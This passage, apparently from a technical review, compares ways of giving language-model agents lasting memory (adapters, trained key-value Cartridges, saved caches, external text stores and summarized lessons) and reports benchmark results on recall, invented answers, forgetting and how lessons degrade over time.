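The hypernetwork computes g, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each slot and then rescales the result. One slot could keep a user's lasting preference for short summaries while another takes in a new database address. The hypernetwork then converts the slots into an adapter, which is about 7 megabytes however many sessions there are. On Qwen3-4B, building the memory of one long test conversation took 10.3 seconds.

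A fixed-size adapter cannot keep every name and date exactly, so CLAM also uses an ordinary external store. CLAM saves the sessions there word for word, in pieces of up to 1,800 characters, and copies into the context the five pieces closest in meaning to the question. Suri and Manocha trained the hypernetwork without this store, on up to 900,000 artificial histories, so that the adapter had to supply the answer by itself. They then tested both the adapter and the store on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

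| Base model | Adapter alone | Stored text alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 21.9 | 40.6 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.0 | 40.6 | 51.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8 | 47.7 | 55.3 |

The adapter alone was about half as accurate as the stored text, but it helped when the text search failed. The search missed the relevant passage for 36 percent of the questions, and adding the adapter raised accuracy on those by 12 to 15 points. On LongMemEval-S, a second test with longer histories, the adapter added 1.7 to 6.4 points, and for two of the three models the gain was within the margin of error. About 30 questions in that test concern facts that had changed, like the database address. On these, adding the adapter lowered accuracy in two models and raised it in the third.

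Suri and Manocha left out questions whose correct answer is that the conversation never mentioned the matter, so their results don't show whether the adapter makes a model more likely to invent answers. Their comparison with ordinary training is also weak. With an adapter trained directly on each conversation, Gemma scored 1.1 percent on a smaller set of LoCoMo questions, the same as with no memory, which suggests the training setup was poor. Fine-tuning all the weights scored 33 to 39 percent on that set, well above CLAM's adapter alone, but only 5 to 8 percent on the longer histories, where CLAM's adapter scored about 15 percent.

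Hypernetworks also work on much larger models. *Internalizer* (2026) writes adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights, from documents of up to 4,096 tokens. With the adapter and no document in its context, the model correctly predicted 84.9 percent of the document's tokens when given the correct text before each one, about 22 points better than without the adapter. The test measures how well the model can reproduce a document, which is easier than answering questions about it.

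### Trained vectors in place of text

Eyuboglu and colleagues shrink the KV cache and leave the model's weights unchanged. They directly train a small set of keys and values, called a Cartridge, and load it in place of a long document's cache. A Cartridge with as many key-value pairs as a 2,000-token prompt takes up the same memory as that prompt, however long the original document was.

The researchers first trained Cartridges to predict the document's own text. The model could then recite the document perfectly with 107 times less memory, but it did badly on other kinds of questions. In their solution, self-study, the model writes conversations in which it quizzes itself about parts of the document. Training then adjusts only the Cartridge, with an objective close to the self-distillation loss described earlier.

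On average across several tests with long documents, Cartridges matched the accuracy of the full text with 38.6 times less memory and let a server produce 26.4 times as much output per second. They can also hold documents too long for the context window. One test used a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few speakers, and a Llama model with a 128,000-token window. The model translated better with a Cartridge of the whole book than with as much of the book as fit in its window, and about as well as with a hand-picked selection of the most useful parts. The software can load several Cartridges together without retraining them.

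Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest long-term memory for chatbots as a future use for Cartridges, but their tests use fixed documents. An agent's experience grows every day, and each Cartridge requires a training run. *KV-LTM* (2026) proposes saving each session's ordinary KV cache, without any training, next to the session's text. The text remains the official record, so if a developer replaces the model and the old cache becomes useless, the new model reads the text. The proposal does not yet include accuracy measurements.

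*Self-Consolidation for Self-Evolving Agents* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to trajectories. A model normally converts each token of a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. Yu and colleagues add 20 vectors to the start of the prompt and train them directly, so they don't correspond to any words. In their largest setting, the teacher is the model with 20 past trajectories in its context, and the student is the same model with 8 of those trajectories and the 20 vectors. Training adjusts the vectors until the student takes the teacher's actions, so the vectors have to make up for the 12 missing trajectories.

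The full system also writes text notes that compare successful and failed attempts, and these account for most of its benefit. Adding the learned vectors to Llama 3.1-8B changed average success from 65.2 to 65.1 percent on database tasks and from 49.5 to 50.1 percent on operating-system tasks. The vectors matter more when the trajectories no longer fit in memory. Qwen2.5-7B could not run with 32 trajectories unless vectors replaced some of them. Using more trajectories did not always help, and on operating-system tasks the model's success rate fell from 59.4 percent with 16 trajectories to 56.4 percent with 32.

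### How the forms compare

The table compares these forms by whether a person can read them, whether someone can remove them to restore the earlier model, and whether they last beyond the session. People can read only the stored text, so the other forms are harder to check. They can still question a model that has an adapter loaded. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) does this with no document in the prompt, but the hypernetwork that made the adapter limits how faithful the answers are.

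| Form | Can a person read it? | Can someone detach it? | Does it last beyond the session? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network (Titans) | No | Its contents, but the model needs the network itself | Only if someone saves its weights |
| Existing weights that change during reading (In-Place) | No | Yes, by restoring the original matrices | No, they reset after each document |
| Slow blocks of weights (sleep) | No | Not cleanly, because the fast blocks have changed too | Yes |
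| Adapter from a hypernetwork (CLAM) | No | Yes, but all sessions go together | Yes |
| Word-for-word text beside the adapter (CLAM) | Yes | Yes, piece by piece, though the adapter may keep the content | Yes |
| Trained keys and values (Cartridges) | No | Yes, one document collection at a time | Yes |
| Saved KV cache (KV-LTM) | No, but the text is next to it | Yes, one session at a time | Yes, until the model changes |
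| Learned prompt vectors | No | Yes, but all trajectories go together | Yes |

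## Which place recalls facts and events most accurately?

Accuracy depends largely on how much text the model has to read. The context usually gives the most accurate answers if it contains the right text and is short enough for the model to read well. If the history runs to hundreds of thousands of tokens, a small model can recall recent facts better from an adapter trained by self-distillation. In the most direct comparison so far, an adapter combined with a check against stored text did better than either alone.

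### Eight users and 1,438 questions

Fang and colleagues made that comparison with *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark of long conversations between simulated users and an assistant. Its creators generated the conversations in six stages and had human annotators check their quality. Fang and colleagues selected eight of the simulated users, each with more than 100 sessions and about a million tokens of dialogue.

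After each session, Qwen3.5-9B extracted the main facts as dated sentences. The researchers placed these sentences in the context, saved them in a store for retrieval, or turned them into training questions for that user's own adapter. The same model answered the questions each time, so the differences in accuracy come from where the facts were stored. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each answer, with no partial credit.

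The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "False premise" questions contain a mistake about the user that the model should correct. The last column is a combined method, explained below.

| Question type (number) | Self-distilled adapter | Plain fine-tuning | Extracted history in context | Retrieval | Adapter checked against text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic fact (311) | 54.3 | 9.0 | 50.2 | 33.8 | 59.2 |
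| False premise (304) | 76.0 | 53.3 | 69.7 | 58.6 | 66.1 |
| Changed fact (94) | 29.8 | 3.2 | 18.1 | 26.6 | 35.1 |
| Several facts combined (79) | 24.1 | 7.6 | 16.5 | 10.1 | 36.7 |
| Fact applied to a new situation (311) | 44.1 | 10.0 | 35.4 | 22.5 | 53.4 |
| Never recorded (339) | 81.7 | 88.8 | 70.5 | 89.1 | 99.4 |
| All (1,438) | 59.9 | 36.9 | 51.9 | 47.8 | 66.1 |

The self-distilled adapter beat retrieval for all eight users, by 7.1 to 18.1 points. It also beat putting as much of the raw dialogue in the context as would fit, which scored 51.3 percent. Plain fine-tuning on the same training data as self-distillation did worse than every form of text. Testing only plain fine-tuning can therefore greatly understate how well weights store facts.

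Text did better when its contents were more accurate. The model scored 64.0 percent, above the adapter, with the benchmark's own correct list of facts in its context. Extraction errors thus caused some of the loss from text memory, although the adapter trained on the same flawed sentences. The retrieval system was also fairly simple. It returned the five notes closest in meaning to the question, which may be too few when an answer combines several facts.

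Surprisingly, the adapter beat the extracted history even though its teacher was the same model reading extracted facts. Fang and colleagues suggested three reasons but did not test them. Training on many wordings of a fact may average out extraction errors. The adapter also does not have to find one fact among hundreds, and it may keep facts that no longer fit in the teacher's limited context.

Each question in the benchmark comes right after the session that supplies its answer, when the adapter has just been trained on that session. The adapter's lead over retrieval disappears as the memories get older.

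### When the right answer is that nobody said

Retrieval beat the self-distilled adapter only on questions about things the user had never mentioned. Suppose someone asks the coding agent for the address of a test server that has never come up. With a text store, the model can check the search results and find no address in them. With an adapter, it has no results to check and produces whatever answer its weights make most probable. Fang and colleagues' adapters invented exact salaries and body weights, and sometimes gave a different figure when asked the same question later. The measured rate of invention is somewhat too high, because about a fifth of the answers the grader marked as inventions on these questions were valid refusals.

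The adapters could decline to answer only because their training data included examples of refusals. The researchers removed these examples in a separate test, which used a less accurate adapter and a larger set of questions that included repeats from later sessions. Accuracy on questions about unrecorded matters fell from 88.4 percent to between 0.8 and 3.4 percent, depending on the length of training. Invented answers rose from about 30 to about 60 percent of all answers.

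Removing the refusal examples also raised accuracy on basic facts from 14.6 percent to at least 24.6 percent, and on changed facts from 7.1 percent to at least 21.4 percent. The examples had apparently taught the model to decline some questions it could have answered. A high score on unrecorded matters may therefore mean only that a model declines often, so it has to be read together with the scores on ordinary facts.

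A model's weights do hold some information about what they lack. Fang and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to a fixed refusal sentence after each question. When they compared a random answerable question with a random unanswerable one, the refusal was more probable after the unanswerable one about 92 percent of the time. But this probability did little better than chance at predicting whether the adapter's answer was right. It could therefore help with a question about a server nobody has mentioned, but not with one about a server whose address the adapter has learned badly.

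*Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) addresses this second problem through training. It adds a second adapter that stores no facts and learns only to read the first one. The second adapter learns to give a fact if training wrote it strongly into the first, and usually learns to answer "Unknown" if training wrote it weakly. Developers have to set the threshold between weak and strong. The model invents answers if the threshold is too low and declines everything if it is too high.

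Storing experience as text does not guarantee that a model will decline unanswerable questions either. On LoCoMo's unanswerable questions, which the tests of CLAM left out, the self-distilled adapter was right 10.6 percent of the time, retrieval 4.7 percent and the extracted history 3.4 percent. A model has to report that the text contains no answer, as well as detect it. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compared several memory systems and found that when the most accurate one was wrong, it gave a specific wrong answer 93.9 percent of the time and declined to answer in the rest. For the least accurate system, the figure was 62.7 percent. The most accurate system still gave the fewest specific wrong answers overall, because it made fewer errors, but users had less warning when it did make one.

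### Checking the adapter's answer against the text

Only the adapter was right on 309 questions, and only retrieval was right on 136. Choosing the right one every time would give a score of 69.3 percent. Fang and colleagues first tried to predict which one to trust from the question, for example from how closely it matched the stored notes. The best of these predictors added less than a point, since you can't tell from a question whether the adapter learned the fact well.

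Their combined method waits until the adapter has answered:

1. The adapter answers the question without any text.
2. The software searches the text store twice, once with the question and once with the adapter's answer.
3. A checking model compares the answer with the notes that the second search found, and labels it supported, conflicting or unsupported.
4. If the notes support the answer, the software keeps it. Otherwise the original model, without the adapter, writes a new answer from the notes that both searches found.

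Searching with the answer helps because an answer resembles a stored note more closely than a question does. "The orders database is on the new server" is closer to the note about the move than "Where is the orders database?" Detaching the adapter before the second attempt keeps the adapter's made-up details out of the new answer. The store also has to be up to date. The checker found a conflict in about a third of cases when the store held old values next to new ones, and in about 1 percent after the software merged old values into newer notes.

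The method scored 66.1 percent, 6.2 points higher than the adapter alone, and kept about 38 percent of the adapter's answers. It used the text to answer again every question about something that had not been recorded, and got 99.4 percent of those questions right.

Scores fell only on false-premise questions, from 76.0 to 66.1 percent. The method rewrote 36 percent of the answers to these questions. Retrieval alone had scored 58.6 percent on them, so the method probably replaced some of the adapter's good corrections with worse answers from the retrieved text. In the larger set with repeated questions, rewriting also made 277 right answers wrong, though it corrected 814 others.

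On LoCoMo, the combined method raised overall accuracy from 46.9 to 60.4 percent, but all of the gain came from unanswerable questions, where accuracy rose to 73.1 percent. On each of the other four question types, the combined method scored 1 to 5 points lower than the adapter alone. The value of the check therefore depends on how often people ask about things the agent was never told.

### Does the lead over text hold elsewhere?

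Larger models made better use of text. The table shows Fang and colleagues' overall HaluMem scores for three sizes of Qwen model.

| Method | 4 billion weights | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distilled adapter | 57.4 | 59.9 | 62.6 |
| Extracted history in context | 48.0 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Retrieval | 45.6 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 15.9 | 36.9 | 58.3 |

The adapter's lead over the extracted history shrank from 9.4 points in the smallest model to 1.2 in the largest. Plain fine-tuning also nearly caught up. If the trend continued, the largest commercial models would recall facts at least as well from text as from an adapter, but nobody has run this comparison on them. Retrieval hardly improved with model size, which suggests that its weak point was the search, not the model's ability to read the results.

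The lead also depends on the test. On LoCoMo, which other researchers built, the self-distilled adapter and the extracted history scored almost the same, at 46.9 and 46.4 percent. Both benchmarks use artificial conversations, and real users may mention facts less clearly or contradict themselves more often.

Some of HaluMem's reference answers and grades are also unreliable. All five methods that Fang and colleagues checked failed the same 97 of 173 questions about changed facts and combined facts, the two types with the lowest scores. In 34 percent of these failures, the evidence the benchmark cited did not fully support its answer. In another 11 percent, a method gave the expected answer word for word, but the grader marked it wrong.

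*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a clear advantage for text over adapters in answering questions about single documents. On QuALITY, a multiple-choice test on long passages, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.2 percent with the full text in its context, 63.8 percent with retrieval and 42.4 percent with an adapter and no text. An adapter from an earlier distillation method scored only 30.2 percent, so distillation does not always produce accurate recall. Each document was short enough for the model to read in full, unlike the histories in HaluMem.

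Adapters can still improve accuracy when the context already contains the right passages. Suri and Manocha also tested CLAM with a perfect search that always supplied those passages, and adding the adapter raised accuracy by about 5 points for Gemma and Qwen, though not for Mistral. They suggest that the adapter holds connections between sessions that don't appear in any single passage.

*Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) trains an adapter while the agent is in use. In a reimplementation of this method, Qwen3-4B correctly answered 10.0 percent of a subset of LoCoMo questions when the adapter was trained once per conversation, and 43.3 percent when it was retrained for each question. Knowing the question in advance makes it much easier to decide what to train on, but an agent usually doesn't know the question when it saves a memory.

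### Training compared with repeated summarizing

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, compared training experience into an adapter with summarizing it, as coding agents do when their context is full. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write ten software development conversations of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens and extract 1,146 test questions from them. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

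In each of the summarizing condition's three rounds, software compressed the conversation to about a sixth of its length and added about 60,000 tokens of new work on the same project. After each round, the model answered questions about the original conversation with the latest summary and the new work in its context.

In the training condition, Claude extracted facts from the original conversation and all three continuations. It then wrote 20 short exchanges about each fact, in different styles, which gave about 18,000 training examples per project. The researchers trained an adapter on these examples by plain fine-tuning, and the model answered without any of the conversation text in its context. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

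| What the model had | User's preferences | Corrected mistakes | Project facts | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 31.8 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| Summary after three rounds | 62.0 | 36.3 | 31.5 | 36.8 |
| Trained adapter | 94.3 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 80.4 |
| Full original conversation | 91.1 | 93.0 | 89.3 | 90.1 |

Most of the loss came in the first round of summarizing, when accuracy fell from 90.1 to 43.2 percent. The summaries kept general preferences, such as one for short answers, better than details such as a server address or the correct name of a function. The adapter kept far more of these details than the summaries did, though fewer than the full conversation.

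The study shows that training preserves much more than repeated summarizing, but not that it beats an external store, because it did not test an agent that saves notes or searches the original conversation. The adapter probably benefited from training examples in the same short question-and-answer format as the test, and from the use of one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to write the conversations, questions and training data and grade the answers. The test also included no questions about information that was never recorded, on which Fang and colleagues' adapters did worse than retrieval.

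Plain fine-tuning did much better here than in Fang and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that Dennis and colleagues trained a new adapter on all the facts together, with dozens of examples for many of them. Fang and colleagues kept updating one adapter through more than 100 sessions, which gives later training more chances to overwrite earlier facts.

### How much can an adapter hold?

An adapter can store only a limited amount of data. Its size depends mainly on its rank, the number of columns in the matrix B from the formula W + BA. Back and colleagues trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on made-up names and phone numbers, which the model could not have known or guessed. For each rank, recall stayed high up to a certain amount of data and then dropped sharply. A higher rank raised this limit, but each added weight raised it by less. Adapters of about rank 4 stored the most per weight.

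This suggests dividing facts among many small adapters. With 64,000 tokens of phone numbers, several small adapters recalled more than one large adapter of the same total size, provided the software always chose the right one. When Back and colleagues tested this on research papers and used a search by meaning to choose the adapter, wrong choices could cancel the advantage. Merging several adapters reduced the harm from a wrong choice, but each extra adapter interfered with the facts in the others. Finding the right item, already a problem for text stores, is therefore also a problem when memory is divided among adapters.

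Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, fitted a formula to the relation between rank and the length of the memorized text:

ΔL = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b

ΔL is how much training reduces the model's average prediction error on the text, r is the rank and ℓ is the text's length in tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to each model and kind of data, and C, α and β are positive. A higher rank therefore reduces the error more, and a longer text makes the same rank less effective. The formula closely fitted the measurements for two models with eight billion weights, on both ordinary text and random tokens.

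A low average error does not ensure exact recall. Suppose a server address has ten tokens, and after training the model gives nine of them a probability of 0.99 and the other only 0.3. The average error is small, but if another token has a probability of 0.6 at that position, the model will write the wrong address. The model then continues from the wrong token, so later tokens may also be wrong.

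A model that always picks the most probable token will pick the correct one whenever its probability is above 0.5, because no other token can be as probable. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps improving tokens that have already passed this threshold, so Xu, Hong and colleagues changed the training to concentrate on those that have not. With adapters of rank 32, Llama-3.1-8B recalled 47.0 percent of phone numbers exactly after ordinary fine-tuning and 96.1 percent after the new method. Qwen3-8B reached 99.5 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, so an adapter's capacity also depends on the model it is attached to.

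Dennis and colleagues found that the average error can mislead in the opposite direction. The error began to rise after the third pass over the training data, which normally means that a model is learning the examples too narrowly, but the number of correct answers kept increasing until the eighth pass. The average rose because it was dominated by a few very improbable tokens that mattered little to the meaning. Developers therefore have to test an adapter with questions to find out whether it has learned a fact.

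A larger adapter does not always improve recall. When Fang and colleagues varied the adapter's rank from 16 to 128, accuracy on their larger set of questions stayed between 37.2 and 39.5 percent. In their tests, the training method and examples affected accuracy much more than the adapter's size did.

### What can a model infer from a fact it has learned?

A model may be able to repeat a fact but not use it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, 2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented information either in its context or through fine-tuning, then asked questions that required a simple inference.

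One set of facts described fictional celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*. The training examples gave the name before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was right almost every time when all the facts were in its context, but almost always wrong after plain fine-tuning. Training had made the description more likely to follow the name, but had not made the name more likely to follow the description, and the model chose other names it had seen as answers during training. A coding agent trained only on sentences that begin with "The orders database is on" and end with a server's name might likewise fail when asked what runs on that server.

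The gap was smaller in other tests. Fine-tuning did better than guessing on reversed facts when they belonged to a larger set of related facts about categories of animals and objects. If the training data also state that eagles have wings, for example, the model has another way to connect eagles with birds. Putting the text in the context still worked better than fine-tuning on these reversals and on conclusions that combined two statements. Neither method did well when the model had to work out something's properties from its category alone.

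These results seem to conflict with HaluMem, where the adapter combined several facts more accurately than the model did with the extracted history. The amount of text may explain the difference. HaluMem's histories were very long, while Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in context for their largest sets, because accuracy fell as the context grew. HaluMem also had only 79 questions that required combining facts. Lampinen and colleagues tested a single model, mostly with made-up words, and had it choose between given answers, so the size of the gap may differ for an agent that writes its own answers.

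Lampinen and colleagues closed much of the gap by adding inferences to the fine-tuning data. They had a model read the training documents in its context and write out what followed from them, including reversed statements and links between documents. The fine-tuned model then did about as well on the reversed celebrity facts as the model with the text in its context, and better in several other tests.

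## What does each kind of memory forget?

A context loses whatever no longer fits in it. An external store keeps its text, but a search may miss the right note or return an outdated one. Model weights don't store each fact separately, so training on something new can overwrite something old.

### How accuracy falls with age

The HaluMem scores in the previous section came from questions asked right after the session that supplied the answer. Fang and colleagues also repeated the questions after every 20 further sessions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

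| Sessions since the question was first asked | Number of questions | Self-distilled adapter | Retrieval | Adapter checked against text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,438 | 59.9 | 47.8 | 66.1 |
| 20 | 1,052 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 56.2 |
| 40 | 803 | 36.0 | 42.2 | 51.6 |
| 60 | 593 | 33.6 | 42.3 | 50.9 |
| 80 | 364 | 32.4 | 40.1 | 48.4 |
| 100 | 178 | 32.6 | 36.5 | 43.3 |

Most of the adapter's decline came in the first 20 sessions, and by then retrieval was already ahead. Retrieval declined slowly because its search takes the five closest notes, whatever their age. The methods that put the history in the context did well until the relevant session no longer fit, and then their performance collapsed. This happened by 40 sessions for raw dialogue, while the more compact extracted history lasted until 60. The later rows cover fewer questions because only facts from early sessions can become that old,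 so small differences between those rows mean little.

The adapters' accuracy on questions about things the user had never mentioned rose from 81.7 percent at first to 88.1 percent after 100 sessions, but it fell to zero on questions that combined several facts or applied one to a new situation. Correct refusals therefore raise the adapters' overall score, and their recall of old facts is worse than the table suggests. Refusals probably stayed accurate because every session's training included new examples of them, while most facts came up only once.

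The habit of declining to answer did not extend to facts the adapter had forgotten. Over the first 60 sessions, invented answers rose from 33.0 to 57.2 percent of the total, while answers that left out the information rose from 7.1 to 9.3 percent. A coding agent that had learned the database address this way would be more likely to give a wrong address than to say it no longer knew.

Text methods also do poorly on facts that change. In a smaller test that Fang and colleagues built, these methods correctly answered 66 to 69 percent of questions about stable facts, but only 31 percent of those about facts that had changed. An adapter scored about 30 percent on the stable facts and 8 percent on the changed ones.

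### Why new training damages old abilities

Each weight in an ordinary model affects many unrelated outputs. Changing weights to make a new server's name more probable therefore changes other outputs too, and the usual training objective does not measure that side effect. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), Marek, Cho and colleagues trained a model with two million weights on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and a second kind of addition. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

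How much a model forgets also depends on its spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with six million weights on 100 billion tokens, which used nearly all its capacity, and then trained it further on Spanish. It could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size with less earlier training could improve its Spanish without that loss, as long as the further training also protected its English. Small models trained on a great deal of text, often because such models are cheap to run, may therefore be the hardest to update.

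Multiple-choice tests can miss this damage. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) reports that most of it appeared in tasks where the model has to write something, such as code, mathematical solutions or text that follows detailed instructions, while multiple-choice scores were comparatively stable. Because agents write commands and code, a developer who checks an update only with multiple-choice questions could release a model that has become worse at its job.

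### Replaying old examples

The most common remedy in research on continual learning is replay, which mixes earlier material into the new training, according to Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. Marek and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective:

L = L_new + λ · KL( P(· | θ₀, x) ‖ P(· | θ, x) )

L_new is the error on the new material, x is a piece of old text, θ₀ stands for the weights before the update and θ for the weights during it. The penalty grows as the model's predictions on the old text move away from what they were before the update, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

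Developers often lack the text a model was originally trained on, but the model can generate a substitute. In the four-task test, replaying examples the model had generated eliminated forgetting. Marek and colleagues also taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and the penalty removed almost all forgetting, whether the old text came from the model or from another public collection. Training the model to predict that collection's text without the penalty made forgetting worse than no replay, perhaps because the model then had to learn the collection too.

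Replaying a little of the original training data during finetuning can be enough to limit forgetting. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports a significant reduction in forgetting when this data makes up 1 percent of the mix, and *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also finds a significant benefit from replay. But Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that the amount of data to replay grows with the model's experience.

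Replay can also bring back facts that are out of date. When Fang and colleagues also trained their adapters on saved answers to old questions, accuracy after 100 sessions rose from 27 to 32 percent, but accuracy on changed facts fell sharply because some saved answers contained the old values. If the orders database has moved, for example, replaying an old question about it trains the adapter on the old address. Replay is therefore safer for abilities such as writing code, which don't become false, than for facts, which someone would first have to check against an up-to-date record.

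### Training on the model's own answers

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using reinforcement learning and imitation with dozens of settings for each. With reinforcement learning, the model's earlier abilities stayed nearly unchanged as it improved at the new task, but with imitation it had to lose much of what it could do before to reach the same skill.

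They found that they could predict forgetting from how far the model's predictions on the new task had moved from its original ones. They measured this distance with the same divergence as in the replay penalty, except that x is now a new-task question instead of old text. It accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96 percent in a small image-recognition test.

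Reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitation does because it strengthens answers the model already gives some of the time. Imitation can train it toward answers it would almost never have written. In the image test, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal worked out which set of correct answers was closest to the original model's predictions. Imitating those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of answers seems to matter more than the algorithm.

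Other studies found similar results. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two models to imitate answers from Qwen3-32B, and the Gemma model forgot much more widely than the Qwen model, whose own style was closer to the answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that training a model on its own answers substantially reduces forgetting if the model generates fresh ones on each pass through the data, but answers generated before training began are not enough to prevent it. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that in a Qwen model with three billion weights, imitation disrupted more of the existing circuits (internal parts that work together on a task) than reinforcement learning did, but the model learned the new task more slowly with reinforcement learning.

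Self-distillation also trains on the model's own answers. When Shenfeld and colleagues used it to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three skills in sequence, the model kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with imitation each skill declined as soon as training on the next began. They also trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, on medical answers that included no reasoning. Imitation shortened its responses by more than a quarter and lowered its accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 percent. Self-distillation raised its accuracy to 43.7 percent and kept its responses almost as long.

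Joshi and colleagues argue that such comparisons have made imitation look worse than it is. Developers usually choose training settings by the score on the new task alone, which favors large changes to the weights. On the tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered imitation's score on the new skill by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points more of the earlier abilities. The researchers then chose the settings for each method that gave the highest sum of the gain on the new task and the change in earlier abilities. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percentage points.

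| New task | Method | Gain on the new task | Loss of earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | Imitation | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| | Self-distillation | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | Imitation | 28.5 | 2.7 |
| | Self-distillation | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Law exam questions | Imitation | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| | Self-distillation | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Careful settings removed most of imitation's disadvantage on two tasks, but on the law questions self-distillation still learned more and forgot less. Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of settings. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, gentler imitation matched the gain from reinforcement learning with essentially no forgetting. To find such settings, developers have to test the model's earlier abilities, because severe forgetting did not show up in either the size of the weight changes or the training error.

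Self-distillation can also cause severe forgetting. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. With self-distillation from a fixed teacher, the model learned the first two subjects better than it did with reinforcement learning. After all four stages, however, its tool-use score was 9.9 percent, down from 48.9 percent before any training. A version whose teacher was gradually updated to follow the student fell to near zero after the third stage. The model trained with reinforcement learning improved less at first but finished above its starting point in every category.

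Wang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to how detailed the training signal is. Self-distillation corrects every token, so it can also reinforce the teacher's errors and habits of style throughout an answer. Their teacher was given feedback or solutions, while the teacher in the three-skill experiment was given expert demonstrations, which may help explain the opposite results. So training on a model's own answers doesn't always protect earlier abilities.

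### Changing only a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues limit the damage by changing very few weights. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced one feed-forward layer with a table of a million memory slots, of which each token uses only a small number. Updating every slot that a new fact uses still caused forgetting, because some of those slots also help with grammar or other general tasks. The training program therefore gives each slot i a score:

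score(i) = (slot i's share of all slot uses in the new batch) × log( (N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1) )

N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and nᵢ is the number of those batches for which the model uses slot i. A slot scores high if the model uses it often for the new fact and seldom for ordinary text. Training changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots.

The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time. It learned them about equally well with all three methods, but its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89 percent with full fine-tuning, 71 percent with a LoRA adapter and 11 percent with the selected slots. Training few weights does not by itself prevent forgetting, because an adapter's weights affect every output.

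Most existing models have no such slots. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added them to Qwen-2.5-0.5B by replacing some layers and training the model to recover its general ability. The altered model learned new facts with less damage than ordinary fine-tuning caused. It has only half a billion weights, so the method still needs testing on the larger models that agents normally use.

### How text lessons decay

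Text in a file stays the same until someone edits it. But many memory systems have a model regularly rewrite an agent's records into short general lessons, and errors can build up with each rewrite. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out a rule from a few examples. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The model then went through these puzzles repeatedly, updating its lessons after each one, with the correct solutions supplied. After ten rounds, with the lessons in its context, it failed about 46 percent of the puzzles.

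The result on the 19 puzzles may overstate the drop, because GPT-5.4 could have solved some of them by luck the first time. A larger test used 33 puzzles and ten runs. Average accuracy was 58.5 percent without memory, 55.1 percent after one round of lessons and 38.5 percent after ten rounds. After the tenth round, the model failed 13 of the 33 puzzles in every run, although it had solved each of them at least once without memory.

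Zhang, Lin and colleagues found three kinds of error in the lessons. The model combined experiences that didn't belong together, left out the conditions under which a lesson applied, or tied a lesson too closely to the examples it had seen. In a simulated science laboratory, one lesson recommended a heat source for changing a substance's state, although some tasks required freezing. The coding agent's method for tracing library conflicts could similarly become a rule to check library versions after every failed build, which would waste time when the cause was a full disk.

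Catastrophic forgetting in weights usually follows training on something new, but the lessons got worse even though the puzzles stayed the same. The lessons also became misleading, rather than fading as old knowledge in weights would. Mixing different kinds of task helps protect weights against forgetting, but it made the lessons worse when the model had to summarize the tasks together.

To find the cause, the researchers varied what GPT-5.4 could do with its notes. After 400 solved examples, they tested it on new puzzles of the same kinds.

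| What the model had or could do | New puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6% |
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, but not change or delete any | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not change any | 64.0% |
| Add lessons without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records, with no lessons | 76.6% |

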